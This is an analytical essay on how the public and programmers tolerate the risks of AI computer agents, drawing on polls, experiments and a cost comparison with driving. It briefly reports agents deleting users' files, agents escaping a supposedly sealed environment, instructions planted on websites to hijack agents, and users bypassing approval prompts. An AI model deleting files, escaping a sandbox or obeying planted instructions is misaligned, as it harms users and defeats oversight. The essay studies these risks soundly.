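Control has more evidence behind it than choice as a predictor of tolerance, at least among users. Several experiments found that people use an imperfect system more when they can change what it produces, and that a small amount of control is enough. Feeling in control seems to matter, whether or not the control makes people safer. The evidence for choice is mostly Starr's accident records and studies in which the people who had a choice also had more control.

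The best way to test whether choice or control matters more is to compare people who have only one of them. If control matters more, an employee who must use an agent but approves everything it sends should be more tolerant than a home user who chose an agent that sends email without asking. The reverse should hold if choice matters more.

An experiment could create these conditions at random:

1. Researchers ask people whether they would rather do some errands, such as booking a table and answering emails, by hand or with an agent.
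2. For half of them, the researchers follow that preference. For the rest, a computer assigns the method at random. Everyone knows which rule applied to them. The comparison includes only people who wanted the agent and got it, so both groups liked the idea equally but only one had a choice. (Sele and Chugunova used a similar device when they overrode some participants' preferences 40% of the time.)
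3. Half of each group sees an approval prompt before every important action and can refuse. The other half sees a message with the same information just after the action and can only click "OK". Both versions interrupt the user equally often.
4. The agent makes no mistakes on these errands, so the prompts can't give one group a better accident record.
5. Everyone rates how risky the agent is, states the highest error rate they would accept, and decides whether to connect it to their own email account.

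Suppose that 40% of people with neither choice nor control connect their accounts. If 45% do so with choice alone, 60% with control alone and 65% with both, then control has four times the effect of choice, and each has the same effect with or without the other. If 40% do so with either one alone but 65% with both, then people value control only over something they chose. To reliably detect a difference of ten percentage points, the researchers would need about 800 people who wanted the agent and got it.

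Researchers could recruit another group to play the stranger. These participants would write some of the emails and be told whether the user had to approve what the agent did with them. If the approval requirement reassured them, control would matter even when somebody else has it, and approval prompts could make agents more acceptable to people who never see the prompts.

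## Do unfamiliarity and fear of catastrophe lower tolerance?

Computer agents are new, and many people can run copies of the same model. The usual account of risk perception predicts that both facts will lower tolerance of agents. The hazard surveys gave that account little support, but nearly all the hazards they covered could kill someone, and people may judge digital threats differently.

### Agents on the risk map

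No published risk map seems to include computer agents. The closest is a map of seven digital threats in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025, 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, rated how risky each threat was from 1 to 7. They also rated each one on nine characteristics close to the classic ones. Five of these, including lack of control and the number of people exposed, made up a dread score. The other four, including newness and lack of knowledge, made up an unknown risk score.

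| Threat | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of online credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar of the seven threats, yet only internet browsing was rated less risky. Across all seven, less familiar threats tended to get lower risk ratings (a correlation of −0.56 between the averages). Seven threats are too few to establish a pattern, though the 2013 hazard survey found the same tendency.

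Comparing individuals gives much the same result. Workers who dreaded generative AI more also thought it riskier (0.47), but those who found it more unfamiliar did not (−0.05). People who found malware less familiar thought it slightly less risky (−0.17), perhaps because they didn't know what it could do.

Generative AI's rating is low partly because the table also includes malware, phishing and theft, which are harmful by definition, while generative AI, like browsing, is useful but can go wrong. The workers had also read a definition of generative AI as software that creates text, images and video, with ChatGPT and Gemini among the examples. A computer agent is useful too, but it can cause several of the harms that scored above 6. People might rate it 4 if they think of it as a better chatbot, or 6 if they think of it as a way for criminals to reach their passwords. Its position on the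 map could therefore change quickly after one well-publicized theft.

A much larger survey casts doubt on whether unfamiliarity is a separate dimension of risk perception. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) presents the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, from vaccination to artificial intelligence. About 150 people judged how risky each source was, and about 47 people in a second sample rated each source on the nine classic characteristics.

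When Hussain and colleagues summarized the nine ratings, the first factor resembled dread and correlated with perceived risk at 0.82. The second explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and lack of knowledge were expected to define the second factor, but some of these ratings were tied at least as closely to the first. So unfamiliarity, which looked like a separate quality when researchers studied 30 hazards, partly overlapped with dread when they studied 1,004. A survey that asks people how new and poorly understood an agent is may also measure some of their dread.

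The published analysis treats the list as a whole and gives no separate scores for AI, computer viruses or self-driving cars. A score for AI would be out of date anyway, because the survey ended in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out.

### One user at a time, or everyone at once

Agents are hard to place on the classic scale for catastrophic potential, even if the scale counts lost files instead of deaths. When Claude deleted Baude's lecture notes, nobody else lost anything. But every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses, so a planted instruction that works on one copy will probably work on many others.

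A fault shared by many users doesn't necessarily harm them all at the same time. The fault that made GPT-5.6 delete home folders was in principle present for every Codex user, but it mostly caused damage where protections were off, and OpenAI investigated only a handful of reports. Thousands of people would lose files on the same day only if something triggered the fault for all of them at once, such as a bad update or an instruction planted on a website that many agents visit. Even then, limited permissions or backups would protect some users.

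Shared faults are also harder to learn about from experience. Suppose each of an agent's million users has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a folder this year. About 1,000 of them will lose one, and by the end of the year the company will know the rate quite accurately. Suppose instead there is a 1 in 20 chance each year of a fault that deletes a folder for all million users at once. The expected loss is fifty times as large, but there is a 77% chance that nothing happens in the first five years. An agent with no failures so far could be the more dangerous of the two, so people who remain wary of one after years without a disaster aren't necessarily ignoring the evidence.

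A single rating can't show how large a failure respondents have in mind. If half imagine a single user's mishap and answer 1, and the other half imagine a shared fault and answer 7, the average is 4, a rating no one gave. It would be better to ask two questions, one about how many people a typical failure would hurt and one about the worst failure that could plausibly happen. Slovic and colleagues did something similar for nuclear power when they asked how many people would die in a disastrous year.

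### Fear of much larger disasters

Some people who hear "AI" will think of harms far worse than lost files. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were concerned in September 2026 that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. When people had to choose which worried them more, 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% picked autonomous agents doing it.

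American voters had similar priorities two years earlier. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 large-scale dangers, from biased decisions to the collapse of civilization. Voters thought these dangers were more likely and more damaging than the researchers did, and the two groups differed especially over how much damage misuse could do, for example by terrorists. But both groups thought the collapse of civilization was much less likely than economic or privacy harms, and much worse if it happened.

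That looks like the old disagreement between lay people and experts over nuclear power. The comparison is shaky, though, because only 1.5% of the roughly 8,000 researchers invited by Gruetzemacher and colleagues took part. Many experts are also worried. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes a survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of 24 risks, on average, more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. An agent could cause that much damage without physically hurting anyone, if a shared fault cost 100 million users a little over $1,000 each.

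Fear on this scale apparently doesn't reduce tolerance enough to make most people want a halt. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference for slowing over stopping.

The fear doesn't keep people away from AI products either. A Rutgers survey from the same summer found that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool. If 73% are concerned about human survival, at least 45% must belong to both groups. The two surveys used different methods, so that figure is rough, but even allowing for error, tens of millions of Americans evidently worry that AI could end humanity and use it anyway. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because one person avoiding chatbots would hardly change what future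 AI systems do.

No study seems to have tested whether the fear carries over to a tool that fills in forms, but the Basel data give one reason to expect that it might. Hussain and colleagues used a collection of free associations, in which people see a word and reply with whatever comes to mind. A word's associations predicted 75% of the variation in perceived risk, almost as much as the nine characteristics did (82%). The name "AI agent" alone could make a harmless product seem dangerous if it reminds people of rogue machines.

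The opposing evidence is better. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, people saw far less risk in AI as a helper than in AI that makes independent decisions about their lives. Both statements were about AI, so the word "AI" can't have caused the difference. The Italian workers rated generative AI only slightly riskier than browsing the internet, though they did so before the 2026 warnings.

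So people probably fear AI that decides things by itself more than AI in general. An agent that its maker presents as a helper may provoke little of this fear, at least until it does something nobody asked for. But companies call these products "agents", the same word that the pollsters used for the autonomous systems that might harm humanity. To test whether the word matters, researchers could describe the same product to everyone but randomly call it an "AI agent", an "AI assistant" or "office software", then ask people how risky it is and whether they would let it read their email. If the name changed how risky people thought the product was but not whether they would let it read their email, the fear would have carried over without reducing tolerance.

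### Does familiarity make people calmer?

Perhaps people will get used to agents. Nuclear power still seemed very risky in 2013, even though it had become more familiar since 1978. But hardly anyone has operated a reactor, and using a technology oneself could have a stronger effect on perceived risk than hearing about it for decades.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Half described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48% of those who used it every day. Daily users made up 27% of adults, so about 51% of everyone else must have been worried, roughly 3 percentage points more than among daily users.

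Even a large gap wouldn't have proved that familiarity calms people, because daily users would also be calmer than everyone else if worried people avoided AI. If use calms people and worried people also stay away, the two effects should add up to a wide gap. The gap is narrow, so either both effects are weak or something is offsetting them. For instance, regular use might make some people more worried because they see more of AI's mistakes.

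Trends over time don't suggest that familiarity calms people either. The share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in 2026, while the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Tolerance grew in the sense that more people used the technology, but some of them may have had little choice, since nearly a third of employed adults said that their job required AI.

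Overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46%, but Rutgers found that it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Politics is a more likely explanation than familiarity with AI, which would have had to raise confidence among Republicans while lowering it among Democrats.

To find out whether use changes people's minds, researchers need to question the same people repeatedly in a panel study. Most of the available surveys use new respondents each time, as does much of *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026), which tracked opinions of AI in universities from 2024 to 2026. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) comes closer to a panel study, with yearly questionnaires and long interviews about how Chinese painters' attitudes to generative AI had changed. But painters have a special reason to dislike image generators,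 which may take their work, and image generators, unlike autonomous agents, can't delete anyone's files.

Even in a panel study, users can appear to grow more tolerant with experience because the cautious ones drop out. This could explain Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code skip manual approval about twice as often as newer ones. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 of them let it run without approval from the first day. All 20 keep using it, but 50 of the 80 cautious users give up. Of the 50 people left, 40% let the agent run without approval, twice the original share, even though no one has changed their mind. Anthropic could rule this out by following only its long-term users and checking how they behaved at the start.

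Deciding at random who uses the technology would be better still. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) partly did this by assigning participants an AI system, asking them to talk to it for ten minutes a day, and surveying them every week. A similar study of computer agents would give one group an agent for a month and have another group do the same errands by hand. Everyone in both groups would have to be willing to try an agent, so the results wouldn't apply to people who refuse to. But among willing people, any difference between the groups at the end of the month would be an effect of using the agent.

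Experience with one kind of AI may not carry over to another. Of the 64 students Pochampally and colleagues questioned, 75% were very or extremely familiar with chatbots, but only 64% said they had used an agent. Most still preferred shared or manual control. The researchers conclude that wanting control doesn't come from unfamiliarity with technology in general. That is reasonable, but the students could still have been cautious because agents in particular were new to them, and the study had no group of experienced agent users for comparison.

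Knowledge can also make people confident about their own safety without making them think the technology is safe. Carbone and colleagues asked the Italian workers to rate their risk compared with people of the same age and computer skills, from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). Workers outside IT averaged −0.56, and IT workers averaged −1.12. Expertise can't justify the IT workers' lower average, because they were comparing themselves with equally skilled people, and most of a group can't be much safer than people just like them. The IT workers did report taking more precautions, but they may have assumed that their peers took fewer.

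Self-assessed knowledge of AI can be just as misleading. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and all adults got 48%. Guessing would have earned about 50%. If familiarity makes people more tolerant of agents, it could be because they feel well informed, in which case they would be no better prepared for an accident than beginners.

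### Small accidents with large effects

Unfamiliarity may matter more after an accident than before one. Slovic's best-known example is Three Mile Island. The accident killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few or no later cancer deaths. Yet it devastated the company that owned the reactor, raised costs across the industry and increased opposition to nuclear power. Slovic thought it might also have made people more hostile to other complex technologies, such as chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. A train crash can kill far more people and have little effect beyond the victims and their families, because the public already understands how trains fail.

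An accident like Three Mile Island is a signal event, meaning that people take it as a warning of worse to come and its effects exceed its direct harm. This reaction can be sensible. Suppose an old technology has had 100 accidents in a million uses and a new one has had one in 10,000, the same rate. One more accident raises the estimated rate by 1% for the old technology and doubles it for the new one.

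This may be how unfamiliarity can affect tolerance despite having almost no correlation with perceived risk. A survey taken during a period without accidents would find people fairly relaxed about a new technology, and would give little warning that a single bad accident might turn them against it.

The file deletions by GPT-5.6 had some features of a signal event, because a new kind of product had destroyed people's work in a way its maker hadn't intended. Technology writers covered the deletions, and OpenAI publicly explained the fault, which it had patched by late August 2026.

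The polls show little sign that the public took this as a warning about AI. In late September, 53% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Both figures had barely changed since the end of March, even though the warnings about rogue agents had also come during that time.

That doesn't rule out a smaller effect. With two polls of about 1,000 people each, a change of less than 4 percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance. If one adult in twenty had heard about the deletions and a fifth of those had turned against AI, the national figure would have moved by only one point. The question was also about AI in general, so people could have lost faith in coding agents without changing their answer.

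Other polls found more movement. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. The deletions probably don't explain a difference that large, since faults in coding agents affect people regardless of party.

This accident might have worried people less than Three Mile Island did because OpenAI could say exactly what had happened and fix it, and because most of the deletions occurred with the protections off, so cautious users could believe it wouldn't happen to them. A company can't always count on those advantages. Only 24% of Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, so an explanation that depended on the company's word might convince few people. An accident at the default settings,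 with no known cause, would probably be a much stronger signal.

People who use agents may also notice signals that the wider public misses. In interviews for *PrivWeb* (2025), participants were unsure what browser agents did with their data, and said that public events and other people's bad experiences had added to their distrust. The study was small, and people don't always know where their distrust comes from, but it suggests looking for signal events among users first. OpenAI could compare how many Codex users chose full access before and after the reports of deleted files, and other companies could do the same. If only Codex users became more careful, they probably took the reports as a warning about OpenAI, but if users of rival products did too, they probably took them as a warning about agents in general.

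## What people say about agents and what they do with them

Most people polled want an agent to ask before it acts, but usage figures published by Anthropic show that many users have told their agents to stop asking. Some of this difference arises because the polls mostly cover the general public, while the usage figures mostly cover programmers.

### What the polls asked

*Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* (Cawley, 2026) reported in October on a Censuswide survey of 2,000 UK adults. Of those surveyed, 34% would give an AI agent no control over their lives. Another 27% preferred an agent that prepares an action and waits for approval, and 23% would let it do routine tasks but wanted to approve the more important steps.

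InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the results (2026) is headlined *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* ("84% of Britons are not ready to give AI agents significant control"). The three groups add up to exactly 84%, so the figure apparently includes people who would let an agent do routine tasks alone. Half of the sample would accept an agent on conditions that existing products can meet. The summary omits the sponsor and the exact question. If Censuswide did ask about control over people's lives, some who refused might still let an agent fill in a form.

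Wording can also make two surveys seem to disagree. In December 2025, 72% of British adults told YouGov they would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. That is more than twice Censuswide's 34%, but those respondents had not ruled out an agent that asks first. In the Censuswide survey, 61% either refused all control or wanted the agent to wait for approval, which is much closer to YouGov's figure.

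YouGov, working with Michael Nevski of the payment company Visa, surveyed 1,000 people in the United States about shopping agents. Of these, 42% said they were very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases for them. Even among these likely users, 81% would not be comfortable with an agent spending more than $100 without authorization, and 67% would use a safeguard that let a person review larger transactions.

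The consulting firm EY asked about past use instead of intentions. In its *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026), 16% of 18,152 adults in 23 markets had used AI that acts without human intervention in the previous six months, and 10% had used an agent to buy something. EY set quotas for age, gender and location but gave every market equal weight regardless of population, so the 16% is not an estimate for the world's population. Its examples of autonomous AI include self-driving taxis, so the share who had used a computer agent is probably lower. EY also sells advice on AI, which gives it a reason to present autonomous AI as already widespread. Only 14% of its British respondents would feel comfortable relying on fully autonomous AI, according to TechRadar's *'Trust is not keeping pace with technological capability'*.

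Two technology news sites have polled their readers about agents on computers. *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line* (Horne, 2026) reports on an Android Authority poll about giving an AI model full access to one's computer. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) reports on an eWeek poll about agents on work computers. Readers chose whether to take part in both polls, so neither can represent the public.

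| Survey | Who answered | What the agent would get | Refused | Accepted with clear limits | Accepted with few limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Censuswide | 2,000 UK adults | Control over their lives | 34% | 50% | At most 16% |
| Android Authority | Self-selected readers | Full access to their computer | 70% | About 25% | Under 4% |
| eWeek | Self-selected readers | Access to their work computer | 73% (suggestions only) | 24% | 3.5% |

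Android Authority's readers probably know more about technology than the average Briton, yet they refused twice as often. They may know more about what can go wrong, but they were also asked for full access, a much larger request than help with routine tasks. Most of their votes date from February, before the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents escaped from a supposedly sealed environment.

### Do people hold back when the task is destructive?

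If people use agents as cautiously as they talk about them, they should delegate less when a mistake would destroy something. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Among the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23% said they would never allow it.

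In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded what 73 undergraduates did when given 16 small tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts. Each task required students to read, create, update or delete something, for example by finding a user and deleting the account. One group of 23 had only the ordinary pages and buttons. Another 25 could also ask a chat assistant to do the work, and the last 25 had the same assistant and were told to rely on it as much as possible.

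The students with an assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, 0.39 per reading task, 0.35 per creation task and 0.25 per update task. They therefore showed no sign of keeping deletion, the most destructive operation, for themselves. But if the type of operation made no difference, gaps this large would still appear by chance about one time in twelve, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. They add that people may respond to risk by using an assistant more carefully instead of less often, which a count of messages can't detect.

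Task order could also have affected the result. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the update tasks earliest on average and the reading tasks latest. If students gradually got used to the assistant, that would have produced some of the same pattern. The records belonged to a test site, so a wrong deletion presumably had no consequences for the students.

Differences between students were much clearer and accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. Some used it for many tasks and others hardly at all, even in the group told to rely on it.

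*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a survey of 203 programmers who use coding agents. Differences between programmers explained 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. But the programmers did distinguish between actions. Only 21% often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, while 36% often let one connect to the internet or outside services without it. So people seem to respond to the risk of an action, but cautious and bold people will treat the same action very differently.

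### How often users let agents act without asking

Anthropic's figures come from product records, so they don't depend on people's memories. Experienced users of Claude Code skip manual approval more often than new users and also interrupt Claude more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong.

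Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing permission prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people don't read the prompts.

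Programmers seem more cautious in surveys. Meyers cites a 2026 survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Both figures could be accurate, because a programmer who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command can truthfully say that they don't use autopilot.

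### Reasons for switching off the prompts

Users who switch off approval prompts complain most about the number of prompts. A coding agent can ask for approval a hundred times an hour, and a user would have to study every command to know whether it was safe. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that the agent stops being faster when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

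*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, often in "YOLO mode", short for "you only live once". In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions. The reports can't show how much damage approval prompts prevent, because nobody knows how many sessions without prompts caused no damage.

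Some users argue that the risk is small because so many people run coding agents and no catastrophe has followed. Critics reply that models become more capable every few months while users keep their old habits. Someone who never decides how much risk is too much could gradually accept risks they would once have refused.

Others accept the danger but think the benefits outweigh it. Critics object that users see the time saved every day but don't see the risk until something goes wrong. They would prefer users to limit the damage an agent could do, and then work as fast as they like within those limits. Some people who worry about much more powerful future AI also consider today's settings unimportant by comparison. But an ordinary agent can already leak data or run malicious software, however dangerous future AI may be.

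A fourth group runs the agent in a sandbox that contains nothing they would mind losing. This is a much better reason, although agents are getting good at finding weaknesses in software, so users should still keep private information out of the sandbox. Sandboxing also makes Anthropic's figures harder to interpret, because a programmer who has risked almost nothing can have the same setting as one who has risked every file they own.

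### Does this behavior show acceptance?

Starr inferred acceptable risk from what people do, and by that method the users who bypass the prompts have accepted the risk. But habit, fatigue, ignorance, pressure at work or a lack of alternatives could also lead users to bypass the prompts, and each would show a different pattern in the data.

If approval is a habit, people will approve a dangerous request almost as readily as a harmless one. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that approval is a habit, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly all requests were safe. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. But they were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own projects.

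Fatigue should get worse during a session and improve after a rest. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop looks like fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main problem, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands when fresh. To separate fatigue from habit, Anthropic could test the same people again the next morning. A refusal rate back at 17% would suggest fatigue, while one still at 5% would suggest habit. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which sounds more like habit.

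Wu and colleagues found that 70% of programmers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about problems probably doesn't make people careless. Bolder programmers may take more interest in agents and so hear more about their failures. Either way, ignorance of the dangers can't explain most of the approval without close review among programmers.

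People may misunderstand what they have allowed an agent to do. Nearly half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules cover the programming language Python. A Python program can do almost anything on a computer, so a rule that seems to permit only one tool gives the agent nearly the same freedom.

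People may also be wrong about who will pay for a mistake. In the shopping survey, 33% of likely users thought the company offering the AI service should bear the main responsibility for an unwanted purchase, and 28% chose the user. TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reports that one in seven Britons fear an agent could get them into legal trouble, and that many would blame its designer. Anthropic holds the user responsible, so someone who expects the company to pay is taking a larger risk than they agreed to.

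Pressure at work should make the same person approve more as a deadline approaches, and more at the office than at home. Salerno and colleagues report that time pressure affects how closely practitioners watch their agents, but 31% said they were more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects. Wu and colleagues found that programmers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, approved actions without close review more often than other programmers did, for most types of action. Deadlines could explain that, but these programmers may also rely on a colleague to check the code before anyone uses it.

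In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default setting required approval for every file change and command, and some programmers avoided this by skipping all the checks. Anthropic then introduced its automatic mode and, in August, made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. If people had skipped the checks only because the prompts were unbearable and they had no better option, the share of sessions that bypassed the checks should have fallen sharply after August. If it stayed at about a quarter, those users probably either don't mind the risk or work in a sandbox. The new default also makes later figures weaker evidence of acceptance, because users who now see few prompts may never have chosen to.

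Members of the public can have even less choice. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* describes a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults in June 2026. Although 42% deliberately limited how much AI they used, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. Usage figures for AI products may therefore include people who would rather not use them.

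Users who bypass the prompts therefore show only that they would rather have an agent that might delete something than one that keeps interrupting them. They may still think the risk is too high. When Wu and colleagues asked programmers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were limits on agents' actions, a better view of those actions, or a way to undo them.

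### Why long use still counts

Survey answers are imperfect evidence too. Most people in the Censuswide survey had probably never used a computer agent, so they had to imagine one. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and half of the programmers in Wu and colleagues' survey had used agents for at least a year. These users have seen agents misunderstand instructions and could lose their own work, yet they keep using agents. Their continued use is better evidence of whether people will tolerate agents than opinions about an unfamiliar product are.

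The rise in interruptions seems to support this argument, because users who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. But these users may not be watching for danger. The programmers in Wu and colleagues' survey intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a bad approach (54%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

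People also learn much more from experience about common mistakes than about rare ones. If an agent causes a disastrous loss once in 10,000 sessions, a user who has completed 750 sessions has a 93% chance of never having seen one. Long use is good evidence that people tolerate an agent's everyday errors, but they could still change their minds after a disaster. Long use also doesn't show what the people whose messages the agent reads would tolerate.

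### Not using an agent isn't the same as opposing it

People can also support a technology they don't want to use. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 American adults about 12 imaginary services, such as a chatbot that raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls, or a robot that gives directions in a hospital. Participants rated how much they would seek out each service, how much they would avoid it, and how glad they would be that it existed for others who wanted it.

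On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents rated the services an average of 0.20 higher for others than for themselves (0.8 of a point on the original five-point scale). The gap appeared in all 12 cases. The obvious reason is that people don't always need a service themselves. Someone whose parents are young and healthy has no use for a fall alarm but can be glad that other families have one. The researchers therefore treat the question about avoiding a service as the more direct measure of rejection.

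The same distinction matters for computer agents. In the Android Authority poll, nearly two in five of those who refused said they weren't interested, and the rest cited security. In EY's survey, 84% had not recently used AI that acts without human intervention, but not all of them were opponents, since more than a third of respondents liked the idea of AI applying discounts automatically at the checkout.

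Support for other people's agents might be weaker than Mathur and colleagues' results suggest, though. The researchers told participants to assume that each agent performed at least as well as an average person, and the services mainly affected those who used them. It is easy to be glad that a stranger can have a fall alarm, but people might be less glad that a friend can use an agent that reads their emails to that friend. Someone could welcome agents for other people, never install one, and object as soon as a friend's agent opened their message. Usage figures would show that this person doesn't have an agent, but not what they think of other people's agents.

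## Does the comparison with cars hold?

The argument from driving depends on comparing the expected harm from a year of driving with the expected harm from a year of using an agent. The figures for cars are good because governments count road deaths. Nobody publishes how often agents cost their users money, so the figures for agents have to be assumed.

### The calculation

NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates that about 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). The AAA Foundation's *American Driving Survey* found that drivers averaged 31.1 miles a day in 2024, or about 11,350 miles a year. At NHTSA's fatality rate, that mileage works out to about one death a year for every 8,000 drivers.

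To compare a death with a lost file, we need to put a price on both. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated annually) values a "statistical life" at $14.2 million for 2025. This figure is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and isn't the price of any particular person's life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the risk of death from an average year of driving costs about $1,770.

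For the agent, assume that each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $500 loss, and that a user gives it 1,000 tasks a year.

| | Driving | Computer agent (assumed figures) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses in a year | 891 trips | 1,000 tasks |
| Chance of the harm per use | 1 in 7.1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of the harm | $14.2 million | $500 |
| Expected cost per use | About $2 | 5 cents |
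| Expected cost per year | About $1,770 | $50 |

On these figures, driving costs about 35 times as much as the agent. Other official numbers don't change that much. Insurify's *Average Miles Driven Per Year in the U.S. (2026)* quotes a government average of 13,482 miles for 2022, which would raise the cost of driving to about $2,110. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a lower death rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would reduce the cost to about $1,640. (Roads were also safer than average in the first half of 2025, so the rate for the whole of 2026 may be higher.)

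The $1,770 includes risk to people other than the driver, because the death rate counts passengers, cyclists and pedestrians. The calculation leaves out injuries and damaged cars, just as the agent's $50 leaves out embarrassment and leaked medical records.

An agent would have to do far worse than assumed to match a car's expected harm. It would have to lose $500 on one task in 280, or about $17,700 each time it failed. So the premise that an agent does less expected harm than a car is plausible for someone who uses an agent a few times a day and suffers only ordinary mishaps.

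### How the agent could cost more

An agent can do far more than three tasks a day. Few people have time to drive ten times as much as they do now, but an agent can work all night. At 100 tasks a day and the same failure rate, the expected cost is $1,825 a year, slightly more than the cost of driving.

The calculation also assumes that failures are small and separate. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance each year that an attacker exploits a flaw shared by every copy of the agent and takes $40,000 from the average user. That raises the yearly cost by $2,000 to $2,050, and driving is now cheaper. These figures are also invented, and they are pessimistic because banks might block or reverse many of the transfers. But a few years without an attack wouldn't disprove them.

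How large a risk seems also depends on whether it is counted per trip or over a lifetime. In *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, which uses figures from the 1980s, Slovic points out that a single car trip has about a one in 4 million chance of killing someone, which seems negligible. But people make about 50,000 trips in a lifetime, and about one person in 140 dies in a car accident. These figures are somewhat inconsistent, since 50,000 such trips would carry a risk of one in 80, but either lifetime figure is a better reason to wear a seat belt than one in 4 million.

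A company could describe the assumed agent as 99.99% free of losses per task, while a critic could use the same failure rate to say that 63% of users will lose $500 at least once in ten years. A fair comparison has to use the same period for both the car and the agent. Comparing the risk of a lifetime of driving with the risk of a single task would make the agent look far too safe.

### Do people find the risk of cars acceptable?

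About 94% of Americans aged 16 and over drive at least occasionally, according to the AAA Foundation, so nearly all of them tolerate the risk, though they don't necessarily consider it acceptable.

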